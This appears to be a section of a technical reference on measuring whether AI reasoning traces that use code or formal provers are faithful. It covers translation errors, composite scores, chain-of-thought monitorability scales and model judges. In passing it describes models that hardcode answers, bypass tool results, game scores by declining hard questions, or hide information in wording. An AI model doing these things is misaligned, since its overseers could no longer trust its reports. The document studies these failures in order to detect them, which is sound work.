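The general-purpose models had lower FPRs than the specialized ones. Their prompt included an instruction not to correct mistakes and examples of false statements translated as written, so the prompt may explain some of the difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a lower overall bound than Goedel on every dataset.

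Silent correction could undermine checkers such as VeryTrace, which converts a model's prose into typed steps before evaluating them. If the conversion turned a mistaken "8 − 2 = 5" into "8 − 2 = 6", the checker would correctly pass the converted step, but the mistake would remain in the model's prose.

### What the lower bound misses

The bound does not detect semantic drift. Cornish and colleagues give the extreme case of a translator that writes 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. This translator would have a bound of zero, the best possible score, even though it discards the content of each step.

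The seating question has less extreme examples. Suppose the original step is "18 seats are open" and the altered step is "22 seats are open". A translator that reads "2 of them" as two in all would produce 3 × 8 − 2 = 18 and 3 × 8 − 2 = 22. The prover would refute the first and prove the second, so the benchmark would detect both errors. A translator that halves the number of cities would pass both tests despite using the wrong method, because (6 ÷ 2) × 6 = 18 is true and (6 ÷ 2) × 6 = 22 is false.

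The bound also depends on the prover. If the prover can neither prove nor refute a translation, the benchmark does not count it as a failure, so a stronger prover could raise the bound even if the translations stayed the same. A high bound is good evidence of unfaithful translation, but a low one may mean that the translator is good, that its errors preserve truth values, or that the prover is weak.

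A single figure can also hide which kinds of failure a system produces. Goedel had the lowest bound of the four specialized systems despite its frequent silent corrections, because it produced fewer unusable translations and fewer false versions of valid steps. Someone using Lean to detect mistakes would care more about Goedel's FPR than its rank.

### Translation errors in solver-based reasoning

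Models also often make errors of meaning when they state a word problem for a solver, which is a different task from translating a mathematical step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three models write programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, and ran them on 4,577 sets of inputs. The models either wrote their own search in plain Python or stated the constraints for the OR-Tools solver, using Python or the constraint language MiniZinc. The table gives the share of returned solutions that passed a separate check.

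| Model | Plain Python | Python with OR-Tools | MiniZinc with OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 83.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.2% | 89.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

With plain Python, a wrong solution may come from a faulty search or a misreading of the problem. OR-Tools does the search itself, so a wrong solution there points mainly to how the model stated the problem. Between 7.5% and 16.1% of OR-Tools solutions failed the check, even though the programs ran and returned an answer in the required format.

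MiniZinc had the highest pass rates among returned solutions but returned fewer of them. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 52.2% of all cases correctly with MiniZinc and 70.2% with Python and OR-Tools. Evaluations therefore have to report the number of solutions returned alongside the pass rate, or a system could improve its score by failing to answer difficult questions.

Asking for a faster program sometimes made the translation worse. With Python and OR-Tools, DeepSeek's pass rate fell from 83.9% to 67.8% when the prompt also asked for efficiency. An audit found that models given this prompt sometimes added limits on the possible values without verifying them. Such a limit can exclude the correct solution, and the solver then faithfully searches the wrong set of possibilities.

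Longer problems also seem to be harder to translate. *Logic-LM* had suggested that stating a problem formally should be about equally difficult however many steps its solution needs. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tested this on artificial logic problems that needed between 1 and 17 steps. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver-based method kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had on the shortest problems, while chain-of-thought kept 62.2%. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke attribute the solver-based method's loss to translation, since models had more trouble defining terms and using them consistently as the problems grew.

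The type of error also changed with the size of the model. Small models often wrote formulas that the solver could not parse. Larger models nearly always wrote valid formulas, and their remaining errors were mostly in what the formulas meant. As more programs run, a larger share of the errors can therefore be ones that the solver cannot report.

Having two models translate the same question independently can expose some translation errors. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems whose answers come from running formal translations, used two models, several audits and human experts. It still warns that misreadings shared by the translators may remain in the published answers.

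## One grade or a profile of measurements

A developer comparing two systems would like a single score for how faithful each system's traces are. That score could combine the executed share, causal reliance, the use of tool results and translation fidelity. An analyst first needs to decide what the score is for, and then test candidate scores on traces with known faults.

### Requirements for a grade

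A grade of process faithfulness should meet at least four requirements:

1. It stays the same when someone rewrites the code in an equivalent form.
2. Steps that the answer does not use have no effect on it.
3. It is lower when the program inherits its answer from free text.
4. It is lower when the model bypasses the program or its result.

The executed share fails the first two, since merging two operations lowers it and adding an unused line raises it. It also fails the fourth, because a model that reports its own 18 instead of using Python's leaves a trace with the same 11 steps, so the share is the same.

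Some proof checkers already meet the second requirement, which is the easiest. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes certificates from the solver Z3, which list the steps showing that a set of constraints has no solution. The checker works backward from the final contradiction, and only the steps it reaches have to pass. The format uses "hole" to mark any step that Z3 cannot yet justify, and a hole always fails. An analyst could likewise list the six country labels in the seating trace as holes, instead of letting the executed steps around them raise the score.

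### Three traces of the seating question

Trace A is the original seating trace. Trace B has one passage of prose that solves the whole problem, followed by the program text `print(18)`, Python's output, and a sentence restating that output. Trace C is trace A with the staff seats misread as two in the whole room, so Python returns 22.

| Trace | Calculation in Python | Answer | Executed steps | Executed steps without the closing sentence | Executed dependencies |
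|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × (8 − 2) | 18 | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| B | None | 18 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| C | 3 × 8 − 2 | 22 | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |

Counted by steps, A scores barely higher than B. If the system returns Python's output directly, neither trace has a closing sentence, and the hardcoded trace ranks higher. B's score also depends on how the analyst divides its prose into steps. If the same passage counts as five steps instead of one, B's share falls from 1 of 4 to 1 of 8.

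Counting dependencies ranks A above B either way, but only when the prose is visible. If the provider hides the model's reasoning and the system returns Python's output directly, B consists of a program and its result. B's only dependency is then executed, so its executed share is 100%.

B is an extreme case of a more common pattern. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes models that complete a derivation in prose and then run code only to confirm the answer, so the interpreter computes nothing new. Every step of that confirmation would still count toward the share of executed steps.

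No count can separate A from C, because they have the same number of steps of each kind and the same number of arrows.

### Average, product and lowest score

Combining the executed share with the other measurements might correct these rankings. It helps to split causal reliance into whether changing the earlier working changes Python's result, and whether changing Python's result changes the final answer.

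In the next table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Traces A, B and C are scored as if the model follows Python's result, and the table adds a version of A in which the model bypasses the result. B scores 0 for translation because `print(18)` prints 18 for any list of cities.

| Trace | Executed share by steps | Result relies on the working | Answer relies on the result | Translation fidelity | Average | Product | Lowest |
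|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| A with a bypass | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

The average ranks the traces sensibly, but it lets a high score on one measurement make up for a low score on another. C and the bypassed version of A both get 0.57, although one system misread the question and the other ignored a correct result. The program that counts cities instead of countries would get 0.65, ahead of C, only because its executed share is 60%.

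B's average also depends on how the analyst tests reliance. B scores 0 for relying on its working because editing the prose has no effect on a finished program. If the analyst let the model rewrite the program after the edit, the model might write `print(24)`. B's reliance score would then be 1 and its average 0.56, almost the same as C's.

Multiplying the component scores assumes that every component is necessary. The product is zero for B, C and the bypassed trace, which may suit a user deciding whether to rely on an answer but doesn't help a developer find the fault. The executed share also limits the product, so A gets only 0.27, and merging two lines of its code would lower that to 0.20. Using the lowest component score has the same problem. It also assumes that the components share a scale, so that an executed share of 0.27 is worse than translating half of all questions correctly,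 and there is no evidence for that.

Leaving out the executed share removes the dependence on how someone writes the code. The other three measurements are yes-or-no for a single trace and become rates over many traces. Multiplying these rates to find the share of traces that pass every test assumes that the different kinds of failure are independent. Suppose a system translates 80% of questions faithfully and relies on the tool's result in 80% of traces. The product is 64%, but the share of traces that pass both tests could be anywhere from 60%, if different traces fail each test, to 80%, if the same ones fail both. An analyst can avoid the assumption by running both tests on the same traces and counting how many pass both.

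### Combined scores in published work

Nwadike and colleagues propose both an average and a product for checking whether steps are valid. If v is 1 for a step that passes a check and 0 for one that fails, the score of a trace with T steps is either

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T or v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T.

Averaging the first formula over many traces gives the step validity rate, and averaging the second gives the verified solution rate. If a checker rejected only the program text in trace C, the trace would score 10/11, or 91%, by the first formula and 0 by the second. Adding valid but unnecessary steps raises the first score. Long traces tend to score lower on the second because every step must pass. If each step had an independent 95% chance of passing, an 11-step trace would pass only 57% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness separately, as how often targeted changes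 to a trace have the expected effect on the answer.

*FACT-E* (2026) instead multiplies a score for faithful steps by a score for how consistently the reasoning leads to a correct answer. The product is meant to show whether a user can rely on the reasoning, and it suits that purpose. It would be misleading as a grade of process faithfulness, because trace C would score close to zero even though its steps show exactly where the 22 came from.

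Another option is to set a minimum for each measurement, as *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) did. GPT-5 wrote solutions to 199 grade-school math problems as typed operations, which let a program reject steps such as adding dollars to a number of objects. A solution passed the looser of two tests if at least 30% of its steps had valid inputs and a chain of typed steps connected the premises to the answer. Of the solutions that passed, 87.2% had the right answer, compared with 40.9% of those that failed.

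Minimum scores prevent a strong result on one measurement from hiding a failure on another, but someone has to choose them. Perrier gives the stricter test's minimum for valid inputs as 50% in one place and 80% in another. The results show that passing predicts a correct answer, but not that the typed steps produced it.

### The 0–4 scales for legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) introduces two graded scales for reasoning text. A language model rates each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

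One of their sample questions asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A complete solution in German to this English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A dreamlike passage in which the numbers appear as clouds gets 2 for both.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, combined the two scales with a geometric mean,

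√(legibility × coverage),

because they consider both properties necessary. The German solution then scores 0 and the clouds score 2, whereas an ordinary average would give both of them 2. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, its mean score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48, and further training recovered 56% of the loss. They also reported the lowest score among four traces for each question, since an average can hide a few very poor traces.

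Emmons and colleagues point out that neither scale measures faithfulness. In another of their examples, the model finds the correct answer, 5, then rejects that method for a wrong one that gives 2.92, but still answers 5. The trace gets full marks because it contains the necessary reasoning, even though its reasoning ends at a different number.

The prose in trace B would also get full marks, and so would trace A for a reader who knows Python. Trace C would get no rating, because Emmons and colleagues rate only traces with correct answers, so that a model's ability doesn't affect its score. They also use only problems hard enough that a model needs to write out its reasoning, because on easy ones the text may be a justification added afterwards. On these hard problems, five models from 2025 scored between 95% and nearly 100% of the maximum on both scales.

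### How well model judges grade

Scales like these depend on the judge. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three models as judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which humans had approved every step. In one version of each solution, they replaced a middle step with a plausible but illogical one. In others, they deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges for a coverage score.

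| Judge | Broken steps detected | Sound steps wrongly flagged | Broken step located exactly | Coverage score with 70% of middle steps deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 2.91 |

The reference score for coverage in the last column was 2.17, so all three judges scored coverage too high. DeepSeek detected the most broken steps but also flagged nearly three times as many sound steps as the other two. When the judges had to locate an error in a whole solution, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions.

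The reference scores came from GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps, so they are not an independent human standard. Newer judges may also do better. But these results show why an analyst should test a judge on flawless traces as well as faulty ones and report its false-alarm rate. Mittal and Arike tested validity, or whether each step follows logically. A judge could assess validity perfectly without establishing whether a model used the steps it wrote.

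### Tool-induced myopia

More execution does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call it "tool-induced myopia" when a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the code can compute. In their main example, a model without tools derives the minimum of an expression, while the same model with tools searches for it numerically. Both get the right answer, but the model with tools never shows that no smaller value exists.

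They compared seven models with and without an interpreter on 1,000 competition problems for which Python was useful but not sufficient. The table gives averages over the models. All measures except accuracy cover only solutions with correct answers.

| Measure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
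| Preferred by a model judge in a direct comparison | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Score from a model trained to check steps | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The average decline in reasoning was modest, and the models differed. The judge preferred the solutions with tools for Claude Opus 4 and, very narrowly, for o4-mini. Within most models, though, reasoning scores got worse as the number of tool calls rose. Harder problems may need more calls, so this comparison does not prove that the calls caused the decline. In a manual check of solutions that the automatic measures had flagged as suspicious, 54.3% showed tool-induced myopia, which is not an estimate of how common it is among all solutions.

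A numerical search that tries hundreds of values could have a faithful trace and, depending on how the analyst counts steps, a very high executed share. Someone who needs a proof should therefore grade the argument's quality separately and not infer it from the executed share.

### Does a grade give false assurance?

A score next to a trace could make users trust the trace too much. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge relying on a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and a score of 0.82 might make that judge even more confident. Developers could also raise the score without making the trace more faithful, for example by running trivial lines of code.

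Defenders of a single grade usually argue that a yes-or-no label hides more. "Computed with code" would apply equally to traces A, B and C, although one has a hardcoded answer and another has the wrong answer. A grade can at least show that a guarantee covers only part of a trace. This is a good argument against labels, but it does not favor a single number over several. Scoring B at 25% and A at 27% may be worse than giving both the same label, because the scores look like a precise measurement of a small difference.

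In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) consider what AI companies should publish about how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. They recommend a set of faithfulness tests rather than a single one. A trace can justify an answer the model had already reached, accompany a computation without describing it, or hide information in its choice of words, and no single test detects all three failures. Reporting several measurements also makes gaming easier to notice, since a developer who improves one and neglects another gets an inconsistent profile.

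Their wider framework is a chain of five conditions, from whether the reasoning exists as text to whether reading it improves monitoring. When several conditions fail, the earliest failure shows where monitoring first broke down. For a mixed trace, a similar order would be translation, then the program's calculation, then the use of its result. Trace C fails first at translation, and the bypassed version of A fails first at the use of the result, so this order separates two traces with the same average. Trace B also fails first at translation, so the analyst would still need to report that its answer is hardcoded.

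A combined score can also conceal a measure that does not work. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures on two models, one of which was expected to be more faithful than the other. One necessity measure clearly separated the models but ranked them in the wrong order. Averaged with the other measures, it would have pulled the combined score in the wrong direction unnoticed. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) also argues for reporting several measures, because without direct knowledge of a model's reasoning there is no standard to check any of them against.

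A profile has drawbacks too, because it doesn't rank systems and lets a company draw attention to its best result. Comparison is even harder when companies use different tests. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define and measure these properties differently, and that none had published a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind does report legibility in line with the 0–4 scale.

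### A reporting template

The template below is this reference's proposal, not an established standard. It reports the executed share as a description of the trace, separately from the test results. The right-hand column contains the entries for trace A.

| Item | What to report | Trace A |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The final answer and whether it is correct | 18, correct |
| Record | Whether the log is complete and any reasoning is hidden | Complete, with no hidden reasoning |
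| Executed share by steps | The count after removing unused steps, and the rule for dividing steps | 3 of 11 (27%), with one step per label or arithmetic operation |
| Executed share by dependencies | The count and the kinds of arrow included | 11 of 18 (61%), including arrows from the program text to the labels |
| Generated inputs | Values that the program takes from the model's memory | Six country labels |
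| Inherited answer | None, partial or complete | None |
| Reliance of the result on the working | Each value changed and the new result | London changed to Canada: 24. London changed to United States: 18. London and Dover both changed to United States: 12 |
| Reliance of the answer on the result | The false results tried inside a real call, and the answers that followed | Not tested |
| Judgement | How often the model accepts correct results and rejects false ones | Not tested |
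| Translation fidelity | The method of checking and any faults found | Read by hand, with no faults found. The program gives 12 seats for two countries and 24 for four, as it should |
| Model judges | The judge used and its rate of false alarms | None used |

The two items are untested because they need a model that can answer again after a change, and trace A is an invented example that no model wrote. Leaving them blank could mislead a reader into assuming that the closing sentence relied on Python's 18.

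A user who needs a yes-or-no decision can set minimum conditions on this profile. One reasonable set is that the program inherits no part of the answer, that the final answer relies on the program's result, and that the translation has no known faults. Trace B fails the first condition and trace C fails the third. Trace A meets the first and third but cannot pass until someone tests the second.
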